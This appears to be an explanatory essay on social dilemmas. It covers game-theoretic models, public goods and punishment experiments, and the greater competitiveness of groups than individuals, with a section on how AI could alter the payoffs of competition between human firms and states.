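# Social Dilemmas and AI-Driven Competition Between Human Groups

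## What a social dilemma is, and the games that describe it

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off if all parties make it. Examples include overfishing, air pollution and arms races. Each party can cooperate, by choosing what is better for the group but worse for itself, or defect, by choosing what is better for itself but worse for the group. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have since adopted it.

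In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980) defined a social dilemma by two conditions: each person gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone gets a lower payoff if all defect than if all cooperate. In one of Dawes's examples, residents of Eugene, Oregon, were asked to walk or cycle during a pollution alert. A single car adds almost nothing to the smog, and a cyclist breathes the exhaust of everyone who drove. So each resident does better by driving, though all would be better off if everyone cycled.

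### The prisoner's dilemma and its neighbours

The simplest social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they wanted to know whether real people would settle on what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. They persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times. The only equilibrium was for both to defect in every round, but Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that one player cooperated 68 times and the other 78. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, one defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

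The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Eric Rasmusen (2005), who traced Tucker's unpublished notes, dates them to May 1950. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor weapons charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

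Four payoffs describe any game of this kind. T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates. R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate. P, the punishment, is what each player gets when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. In the tables that follow, the row player's payoff comes first.

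| Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Row defects | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 8 by defecting and 6 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives a player more whatever the other does. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating. This outcome doesn't require either player to be malicious or to know what the other wants.

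Changing one number in this table produces a different game. If the temptation falls from 8 to 5, exploiting a partner is worth less than working with one.

| Stag hunt: R > T > P > S | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can slip away and catch a hare alone. Neither choice dominates, because cooperating is best if the other cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they cooperate. Whether they reach it depends on trust. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate only if the chance that the other will cooperate is at least two in three, so a player who has no idea what to expect does better hunting the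 hare.

Now restore the temptation to 8 and make mutual defection a disaster, with P at −4.

| Chicken: T > R > S > P | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Row defects | 8, 0 | −4, −4 |

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A player who is sure that the other will drive on does best to swerve. The game has two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other drives on, and each player prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. With these payoffs, each swerves two times in three, and they crash one time in nine.

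Finally, go back to the first table and cut the reward for mutual cooperation from 6 to 1.

| Deadlock: T > P > R > S | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 8 |
| Row defects | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

In deadlock, both players defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here both prefer that outcome to mutual cooperation. Two states are in deadlock over a new weapon if each would rather both have it than neither, so a treaty against the weapon would benefit neither of them. Deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma can look identical to an outside observer, who sees only two parties defecting.

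Of these four games, only the prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma by Dawes's definition, because it is the only one in which a dominant choice leads to a result that both players regret. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate, also counts the stag hunt and chicken, because in all three games individually rational players can end up at mutual defection.

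Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas have different remedies. Having one player move first, in full view of the other, solves a stag hunt, because the first player cooperates and the second follows. In a prisoner's dilemma, the second player would still defect to get 8 rather than 6, and the first, foreseeing this, defects. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither expects the other to return a day's labour, so neither offers it, and both lose their harvest. People who disagree about whether two states racing to build advanced AI are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt disagree largely about whether T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, is bigger than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

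Cooperation in this technical sense can be bad for everyone outside the game. For example, two firms that both keep their prices high are cooperating with each other, but their customers pay more as a result.

### Many players: public goods and the commons

With more than two parties, a social dilemma becomes a collective action problem, in which a shared benefit goes unprovided because each party can leave the others to provide it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson challenged the common assumption in the social sciences at the time that people who share an interest will act on it. He argued that self-interested people will not contribute to a shared goal, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, unless the group is small or its members are forced or separately rewarded. Small groups may manage some voluntary action, though usually too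 little. Elinor Ostrom, who spent much of her career studying the exceptions, reports that Olson's claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Experimenters study social dilemmas with the public goods game, in which players put money into a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. For example, in a game with four players who start with 20 coins each, every coin in the pot might pay 0.4 coins to each player.

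| Who pays in | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free rider |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | none |
| Three of four | 24 | 44 |
| One of four | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody | none | 20 |

A free rider shares in a common benefit without contributing to it. The lone free rider in the second row keeps 20 coins and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 more. The lone contributor gives up 20 and gets 8 back. Each coin contributed costs its owner a net 0.6 and brings the other three players a total of 1.2, so contributing always benefits the group at the contributor's expense. The same holds for any number of players as long as each coin returns less than one coin to its owner and more than one coin to the whole group.

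The incentive to defect in this game grows with the number of players. If the total return on each coin stays at 1.6 coins while the number of players rises from four to a hundred, a contributor gets back 0.016 of each coin. But this holds only for benefits that people have to divide. Clean air is different, because one more person breathing it leaves no less for the rest. Brennan and Brooks, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that in realistic cases the incentive to defect depends on how many others already cooperate, not on the size of the group.

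Many shared goods also exist only if enough people contribute. If one polluter can spoil a lake, a pact to keep it clean is worth nothing until everyone joins, so the game is a stag hunt with many players. If each of ten parties has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping the pact, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 35 per cent.

The best-known illustration of the many-player problem is the shared pasture in Hardin's (1968) *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everybody, so each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. In Dawes's numerical example, ten herdsmen each graze one 1,000-pound bull, and adding an eleventh bull reduces the weight of every bull to 900 pounds. The herdsman who added it now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the herd as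 a whole has lost 100. If the decline continues at that rate and five herdsmen each add a bull, every bull weighs 500 pounds. The five who added a bull each own 1,000 pounds of cattle, as they did at the start, and the five who did not have lost half of what they had.

Self-interest does not always create a social dilemma. Dawes compared Hardin's herdsmen with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who serve their customers well by pursuing their own profits. The herdsmen face a dilemma because each one's gain is smaller than the harm he does to others, whereas the baker's work benefits other people. Hardin's pasture also had no rules. In a later essay for Econlib, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he narrowed his famous claim, writing that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin.

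Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning taxes, fines and prohibitions that the people affected accept because the alternative is worse. In the tables, a fine on defectors lowers T until defecting is no longer the better choice. Dawes objected that police and inspectors use up some of the resources they protect, so a society that coerces its members into cooperating ends up poorer than one whose members cooperate freely. In some dilemmas, enforcement would cost more than cooperation is worth. Dawes also doubted that material payoffs alone determine what people do. Many people would not rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it. Conscience, norms and concern for others also affect their choices, so a situation that is a dilemma when only money is counted may not be one for the people in it.

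### The security dilemma

In the public goods game, when three players pay in and one does not, the three still get 24 coins each, which is better than the 20 they would each have if nobody paid. Disarmament can leave those who cooperate worse off than if nobody had. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, pointed out that if one party keeps its weapons while the rest give theirs up, it can subjugate them. For a state, S can therefore mean losing its independence.

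*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), presents a theory of international politics that explains how states can arm against each other when none of them wants a war. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, and many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. Householders can put bars on their windows without endangering their neighbours. By contrast, Britain before the First World War needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy large enough to do that would also threaten Germany's trade and colonies.

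Jervis found the payoffs of such a game in a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would have been spent. The memorandum therefore recommended building, but it omitted the fourth possibility, mutual cooperation, in which neither side would build.

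In Jervis's view, the dilemma depends most on how much a state loses if it cooperates and its rival defects. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Cooperation also becomes more likely as R rises, as T falls, as mutual defection becomes worse, and as each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. Making mutual defection worse helps only up to a point, however, because once it is the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into chicken and each side has a reason to look reckless.

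Jervis recommended two devices for states that would cooperate if they expected others to. The first is inspection, which warns states of cheating before it does much harm. The second is dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a state gains little from a single betrayal and risks losing all the later bargains. Both devices depend on states interacting over time, which the payoff tables leave out.

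### When repetition sustains cooperation

Most rivals meet more than once, so if one defects, the other may retaliate in a later round. This threat need not produce cooperation if everyone knows which round is the last. Both defect in the last round because there is no later round in which to retaliate. Nothing done in the round before can then affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher's players did not reason that far back, but their cooperation did break down in the final two rounds.

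An open-ended game is different because cooperation can be an equilibrium. John Nash, the mathematician after whom the equilibrium is named, saw this when commenting on a draft of the 1950 experiment. He described a strategy of permanent retaliation, in which a player cooperates until the other side defects and then defects for ever. If both players follow this strategy and care enough about the future, they can be in equilibrium.

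How much is enough follows from a short calculation. Let d be the weight that a party puts on the next round compared with this one, a number between 0 and 1. It can stand for impatience, for the chance that there will be a next round, or for both multiplied together. Let k be the number of rounds that a cheat enjoys before the other side notices. A party that cooperates for ever earns R in every round, which is worth

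R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A party that cheats earns T for k rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Cooperating pays at least as well as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, and rearranging gives the condition

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains in each round before discovery. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each round afterwards. Keep R at 6, P at 2 and S at 0, as in the prisoner's dilemma above:

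| Temptation (T) | Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest d that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.82 |

In the top row, parties can sustain cooperation even if they value the next round only a third as much as the current one. In the bottom row, they need to value it more than four fifths as much.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so if both parties start there, neither gains by switching to cooperation alone. Permanent retaliation is also fragile, because one misread signal ends cooperation for good. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod made a gentler rule famous with two computer tournaments. Both were won by tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. That result has not generalized well.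 In a later tournament on nearly the same terms, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

Retaliation has another drawback in larger groups because a player who stops paying into a common pot hurts the other contributors along with the free rider. This is one reason experimenters have let players pay to fine individuals instead.

### Five ways AI could change the payoffs

Competition over AI is not necessarily a social dilemma. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum note that a race might bring useful technology sooner, and that it becomes dangerous when each developer's interest in speed conflicts with the common interest in safety. Where a dilemma does exist, AI could make it worse in at least five ways. All five are hypotheses about the payoffs, and each may hold in some contests but not others.

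AI could let the firm or state that gets ahead take far more than before. That would raise T, the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates, without changing R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If T rose from 8 to 11, the minimum d needed to sustain cooperation would rise from 0.33 to 0.56.

Cheating could become harder to detect, because rivals may not notice a change in software, or a model that a company uses only internally, as easily as a new shipyard. If T is 11 and rivals take three rounds to detect cheating instead of one, the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.82.

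A race could also end the repeated game. Retaliation deters only a party that expects to suffer it, so a party that believes the winner will be beyond punishment is in much the same position as a player in Flood and Dresher's hundredth and final round. Even an uncertain belief can undermine cooperation. Suppose a party discounts the next round to 0.9 through ordinary impatience and thinks there is an even chance that the contest will be over by then. Its d is then 0.45, which is too low to sustain cooperation when T is 11.

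Defecting usually takes work, such as writing misleading advertisements or building a rival system, and AI can make cooperation harder to sustain by reducing that work. Suppose the work lowers a defector's payoff by 3 and AI eliminates it. The lone defector's payoff then rises from 8 to 11, and the payoff for mutual defection, P, rises from 2 to 5. The threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.83, even with immediate discovery, because the punishment is now much weaker.

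The last possibility is that fewer people are needed to carry out a decision. An order to deceive customers or attack a neighbour normally requires many people, and Dawes's point about conscience applies to each of them. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, an order that needs fifty people goes through without a refusal about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for an order that needs five. Involving fewer people also means fewer who might tell outsiders, which lengthens k.

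AI could also have the opposite effect. Systems that read satellite images or audit computer code might help people notice a breach sooner. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda raises the possibility of AI systems that can inspect each other's workings and bind themselves to promises, which would make cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma much easier. In chicken, though, being able to make unbreakable commitments favours whoever commits first, and if both sides commit to driving straight at the same moment, neither can swerve.

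## Anger, guilt and punishment in public goods experiments

Dawes pointed out that conscience can stop people from defecting even when it would earn them more. Psychologists call guilt, anger, shame and gratitude moral emotions, and a player who expects to feel them faces different payoffs from those in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma above, guilt as unpleasant as a loss of 3 would cut the payoff for betraying a cooperator from 8 to 5, which turns the game into the stag hunt. If defecting against a defector brings no guilt, such a player cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate but still defects against likely defectors.

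Anger can protect people against a partner who feels no guilt. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagined a thief who covets a $200 briefcase. To get it back, the owner would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. A purely self-interested owner would not go to court, and a thief who knows this can safely take the briefcase. But if the thief expects the owner to be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never loses the $300. The argument works only if other people can tell a real temper from a fake one.

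The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that such emotions evolved because they keep exchanges of favours going. Gratitude prompts people to return a favour, anger stops cheats from exploiting them indefinitely, and guilt leads a cheat to make amends before partners walk away. Gratitude and shame also affect reputation, since people prefer to deal with someone who repays favours and dreads disgrace. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) reviews computer simulations of this idea, in which successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. Cooperation was more stable when the simulated players could express guilt, apologise, forgive or take revenge. Agreeing beforehand on compensation for a breach worked better than punishing afterwards, though raising the compensation past a certain point brought no further benefit. These simulations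 show only that moral emotions could have evolved in this way.

### How often people cooperate

Purely self-interested players would never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but real people often do. In 1995, David Sally combined the results of experiments from 1958 to 1992 on prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, and found that people cooperated a little under half the time on average. Some of those games had several rounds, so the threat of retaliation may explain some of the cooperation. Sally also found that people cooperated much more when they could talk beforehand, even though nothing bound them to their promises.

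Cooperation tends to fade as the game continues. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 such experiments. In the first rounds, players put in 40 to 60 per cent of their money on average. In the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players put in nothing. Players may have needed a few rounds to work out that they earn more by keeping their money, or many of them may have been conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do and stop when they see that they are supporting free riders.

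### Does studying game theory make people defect?

The political theorist Sonja Amadae argues that game theory has spread the behaviour it describes by teaching people to see ruthless competition as the only rational choice. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, Amadae calls it "a crime of some kind" to teach the prisoner's dilemma in Finland, a high-trust society where the students "just cooperate". A reader objected in the comments that game theory does not recommend defection and measures how much better off people are when they cooperate. The reader is right about the mathematics, but a lesson can still change what students expect of each other, and in a stag hunt those expectations determine whether anyone cooperates.

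Amadae's proposed way out is to ask yourself whether you would cooperate if the other person already had. Someone who answers yes values R above T, in the notation of the tables, and so is playing a stag hunt.

Economics students are an obvious group to test because they learn this theory. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that about 60 per cent of economics majors defected in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 39 per cent of other students. But people who choose economics may already differ from their classmates. In 2003, Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier examined this using records of University of Zurich students' donations to two social funds. They concluded that economics attracted less generous people, but that studying it did not make them less generous. More recently, Daniele Girardi and colleagues followed students through four microeconomics courses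 and found no discernible effect on how selfish they were or how selfish they thought others were. Together, these studies suggest that economists defect more, but mainly because of who chooses the subject. Amadae's Finnish students cannot settle the question because they live in a country where people trust each other anyway.

### The Zurich experiments

Fehr and Gächter avoided this complication by recruiting students from every field except economics. In early 1996, 112 of them played the public goods game at the University of Zurich in groups of four, with the same payoffs as in the four-player example above. Everyone played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten with a second stage, in which players saw each other's contributions and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. The first point cost the punisher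 one token, and further points against the same person became more expensive.

If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. If each contributor then spends one token on a punishment point, the free rider loses 30 per cent and ends up with 30.8, less than the 32 he or she would have earned by contributing. If only two contributors punish, the free rider keeps 35.2, which is still more than 32.

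Punishment is also a public good, because it immediately costs the punisher a token, while any improvement in the free rider's behaviour benefits the whole group. A self-interested player leaves punishment to others, so if everyone is self-interested, nobody punishes and nobody contributes. Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction in groups that stayed together for all ten rounds and in groups they reshuffled at random after every round. Even in the stable groups, players could not build individual reputations, because the screen listed the other members' contributions in a new order each round.

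| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Over all ten rounds | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Reshuffled groups, with punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Stable groups, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Stable groups, with punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In groups that kept the same members, 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything they had in the last round when they could punish each other, while 53 per cent of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without punishment.

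Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment, before anyone had used it, and dropped as soon as they took it away. Conditional cooperators would start contributing again if they expected punishment to keep free riders in line, but players who had spent ten rounds simply learning that it paid to keep their money would not. *The nature of human altruism*, a 2003 review, concludes that, depending on the rules, a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate, or a few egoists can lead many altruists to defect.

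### Anger as a motive for punishment

In Zurich, players who had contributed more than the people they punished imposed 60 to 70 per cent of the punishment. The further someone fell below the group's average, the more the others punished them. In the stable groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, and so lost about two thirds of that round's earnings. Of the players in these groups who were punished after giving less than all their tokens, 89 per cent gave more in the next round.

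The experimenters suspected that anger motivated punishment, so they described imaginary scenarios to 33 people who had not played. In one, the respondent and two others contribute 14 to 18 francs each, a fourth member contributes 2, and the respondent then happens to meet the fourth member. The median rating for anger and annoyance was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. It fell to 4 when the respondent and the two others had contributed only 3 to 7 francs each, although the free rider still contributed 2. When asked to imagine being the free rider among generous contributors, people expected the others' anger to be 7, the maximum. If potential free riders expect this much anger, they have a reason to contribute before anyone punishes them.

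Players might also have punished as an investment, paying now to make others contribute later. The two economists addressed this in a second experiment, published in 2002, in which players met only once. According to Roberts (2013), a player could give up one unit of money to take three from someone else. Players still routinely punished people who contributed less than average. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes another test, in which experimenters withheld feedback until after the last round. People punished about as much as usual, which is hard to explain if they were trying to change how others would play.

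*Do humans really punish altruistically* presents a sharper challenge. In one experiment, victims of unfair treatment punished it, but people who only witnessed it did not. The witnesses' feelings also looked more like envy of the unfair person's gains than moral anger. A second experiment suggested that some earlier evidence arose because people are bad at predicting how they will feel, a problem that could also affect answers to imaginary scenarios. But every contributor in the Zurich games was a victim, since each free rider reduced what came back from the pot. The objection therefore applies mainly to the idea that uninvolved bystanders will pay to enforce a norm, and not to the finding that people will pay to punish those who exploit them.

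### Guilt and the response to punishment

Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au tested the effect of guilt in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2003. Among players who had been uncooperative, those in whom the experimenters induced guilt cooperated more afterwards than those in whom they did not. The second study used a bargaining game in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People who felt guilty after making a selfish offer were more generous when they played again a week later. The first study is better evidence that guilt itself changes behaviour, because the second did not assign guilt at random, and those who felt it may have been more considerate to begin with.

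Guilt also affects how people respond to someone else's anger. Hopfensitz and Reuben found in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment* that anger motivated players to punish free riders but also drove those free riders to retaliate. Punishment was an effective deterrent only when the punished players felt guilt or a similar emotion, which subdued their desire to retaliate. A fine that makes free riding unprofitable in theory can still start a feud if the person who pays it feels wronged.

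### Punishing people who contribute

Most of the early experiments took place in a few rich Western countries. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools, from Boston to Muscat. Participants played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

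Players punished free riders fairly similarly everywhere, but the amount they spent on what the researchers call antisocial punishment varied. This means punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but players in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh punished these contributors about as harshly as they punished free riders.

Where antisocial punishment was common, contributions stayed low. With punishment available, players contributed an average of 90 per cent of their tokens in the most cooperative city and 29 per cent in the least. Without punishment, the city averages ranged from roughly 25 to 58 per cent (4.9 to 11.5 tokens out of 20). The option to punish widened the gap between cities and did not raise contributions in some of them.

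Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Players could not see who had punished them, but the most generous contributors were obvious suspects, and people who had just lost money to punishment spent more on punishing contributors in the next round. Low contributors also had less reason to give more where doing so might get them punished too. Across the 16 groups of participants, low contributors raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received where there was more antisocial punishment (correlation −0.87).

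Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. This is a correlation across 16 groups of students, who may not represent their countries. *Culture and Cooperation* reanalyses the same data and finds that cultural background substantially influenced cooperation, on top of differences between individuals and between the small groups they played in. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports that antisocial punishment went up when the experimenters raised the share of cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma. This is evidence against low cooperation causing antisocial punishment, so the low contributions in cities like Athens are more likely to be a result of the punishment than its cause.

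The structure of the game also matters. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) reports experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is traditionally high. In the ordinary public goods game, antisocial punishment reduced cooperation, as in the earlier study. In a second version, the smallest contribution determined what the whole group got, as when one polluter can spoil a lake. Players in this version punished less, contributed substantially more and ended up better off.

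### What punishment costs

Even punishment that reaches the right people destroys wealth. In the 16-city study, each token spent on punishment takes three from its target, so the group loses four. Each extra token in the pot gains the group only 0.6, so it takes about seven extra tokens of contributions to make up for one token spent on punishment. In Zurich, groups that could punish earned less at first than groups that could not. The stable groups were ahead from the fourth round onwards, but the reshuffled groups only in the last two. By the final round, the gains were roughly 20 per cent for stable groups and 10 per cent for reshuffled ones.

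Losses can be much larger where players also punish contributors. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that players in Boston earned more than two and a half times as much as players in Muscat.

The published record may make punishment look more effective than it is. The review article *Punishment* cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies that found the option to punish raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. The meta-analysis also found signs that journals favour studies in which punishment works. Most of the studies that report a benefit prevent people who are punished from retaliating, which they can usually do outside a laboratory.

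In the Zurich experiments, every player could see exactly what three others had given. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, Cosmides and Tooby (2006) argue that human moral intuitions evolved in bands of 25 to 100 people, many of them close relatives, and can mislead people in societies of millions of strangers. Their account of prehistory is hard to test, but punishing cheats in a large society is difficult whether or not it is true. A tax cheat in a large country has millions of victims, but hardly any of them know that he has cheated, and their anger cannot deter him if they never find out.

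## When the players are groups

Each player in the Zurich games decided alone, but firms, political parties and states decide as groups. Since the 1980s, psychologists have had individuals and small groups play the same prisoner's dilemma. The groups defect more often, even though their members feel guilt and anger like anyone else. Psychologists call this difference the discontinuity effect.

### The same game for individuals and groups

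Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues in the United States designed the standard experiment. Takemura and Yuki, in *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*, repeated it with 160 students at Hokkaido University. Some students played one against one, and others played in groups of three against another group. The payoffs T, R, P and S were in the ratio 4:3:2:1. Groups played for three times as much money, so each member could earn as much as a lone player.

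At the start of each round, players had 20 seconds to study the payoffs, and group members could discuss them. Then the two individuals, or one representative from each group, met at a table for 15 seconds and could promise each other anything. Back in their rooms, they had 20 seconds to choose, and each group had to agree on a single choice. The game ended after ten rounds, but the experimenters had told players to expect more. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if players give the next round at least half as much weight as the current one.

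When Insko and colleagues ran this experiment in 1990, individuals defected 5 per cent of the time and groups 51 per cent. In Japan, the figures were 26 and 50 per cent. The gap was smaller there, despite Japan's reputation for group loyalty, because Japanese individuals were more competitive with strangers. In a series of similar American experiments, individuals defected 15 per cent of the time on average and groups 51 per cent.

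*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. But the gap can be much narrower than in Insko's experiment. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025), 398 British students played a single round without talking to the other side. Of those who believed they were voting as part of a group, 74 per cent defected, compared with 63 per cent of those playing for themselves. The gap may have been so small because the two sides couldn't talk. In the 2003 meta-analysis, it was larger when players could talk freely, probably because individuals believe each other's promises more readily than groups do.

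### Fear, greed and anonymity

Psychologists have proposed three main reasons why groups defect more than individuals do. Groups may fear each other more than individuals do, and defect to protect themselves. They may be greedier, because members who want to exploit the other side can count on each other's support. Or members may defect because nobody outside the group can tell who argued for defecting.

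Other games help separate fear from greed. Fear is the only reason to defect in a stag hunt, and greed is the only reason in chicken. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) describes an experiment that compared both games with the prisoner's dilemma. Groups were more competitive than individuals in all three, but the gap was widest in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives favour defection.

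The British students' explanations also suggested both motives. Those in groups reported more distrust and a stronger desire to earn more than the other side. This desire to win matched the pattern of defection most closely. It was also stronger among players with more control over the payoffs, who defected 80 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for their weaker opponents. But students gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choices.

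Discussion within a group also favours defection. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) cites a study that recorded what each member of a three-person group wanted before they talked. Groups defected 91 per cent of the time when two of the three members wanted to defect, but cooperated only 48 per cent of the time when two wanted to cooperate. This bias can't explain the whole gap between groups and individuals. If each member wanted to defect 15 per cent of the time, like the individuals in the American experiments, groups that followed this pattern would defect about 22 per cent of the time, not 51. The other members' presence, or the prospect of facing another group, must also change what people want before the discussion starts.

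The evidence on anonymity is less straightforward because its effect depends on who is watching. In their own experiment, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart assigned 236 women to play either for themselves or for a group of three that would share its earnings. Some expected to discuss what they chose afterwards with the people on their side of the laboratory, and the others expected their choice to stay private.

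| Share of choices that were competitive | Playing for themselves | Playing for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Own side will learn the choice | 14% | 50% |

Privacy therefore made group members less competitive. Those who expected to face their group seem to have defected because they thought the others wanted them to. Pinter, Insko and colleagues likewise found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders accountable to their group competed more than individuals did. Hiding from outsiders, however, may make groups more competitive. Kugler and colleagues compare two experiments in which players decided how much money to give away. Pairs whom everyone in the room could identify were more generous than individuals, while groups of three who conferred by computer were less generous.

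Guilt restrains competition between individuals but can increase it between groups. Wildschut and Insko report that people prone to guilt compete less than others when they play for themselves, but more when they play for a group and are thinking about its members' welfare. They would then feel guilty about letting down their own side.

A rival explanation is that groups understand the game better. Kugler and colleagues found that in most games, groups behave more like the rational, selfish players of game theory than individuals do. That could explain why groups defect in a single round, but in the repeated game, two groups that keep defecting earn a third less than two that cooperate, so a better understanding should have led them to cooperate more. In another experiment in the review, groups managed a resource with more foresight than individuals when they had it to themselves, but competed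 more when others could also draw on it.

### When groups compete less

In the 2003 meta-analysis, the gap was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate, when members decided separately, and when the two sides' interests conflicted only mildly. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, compared two versions of chicken and found no gap between groups and individuals when the penalty for mutual competition was very large. They likened this to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because neither would survive it. Groups can also cooperate better than individuals when the players' interests coincide. In six coordination games that Kugler and colleagues review, teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals and earned more.

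### Helping your own group at another's expense

In the experiments so far, each group acted as one player. In real conflicts, members also have to decide whether to make sacrifices for their side. The psychologist Gary Bornstein studied this with the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, in which giving to one's own group harms a rival group.

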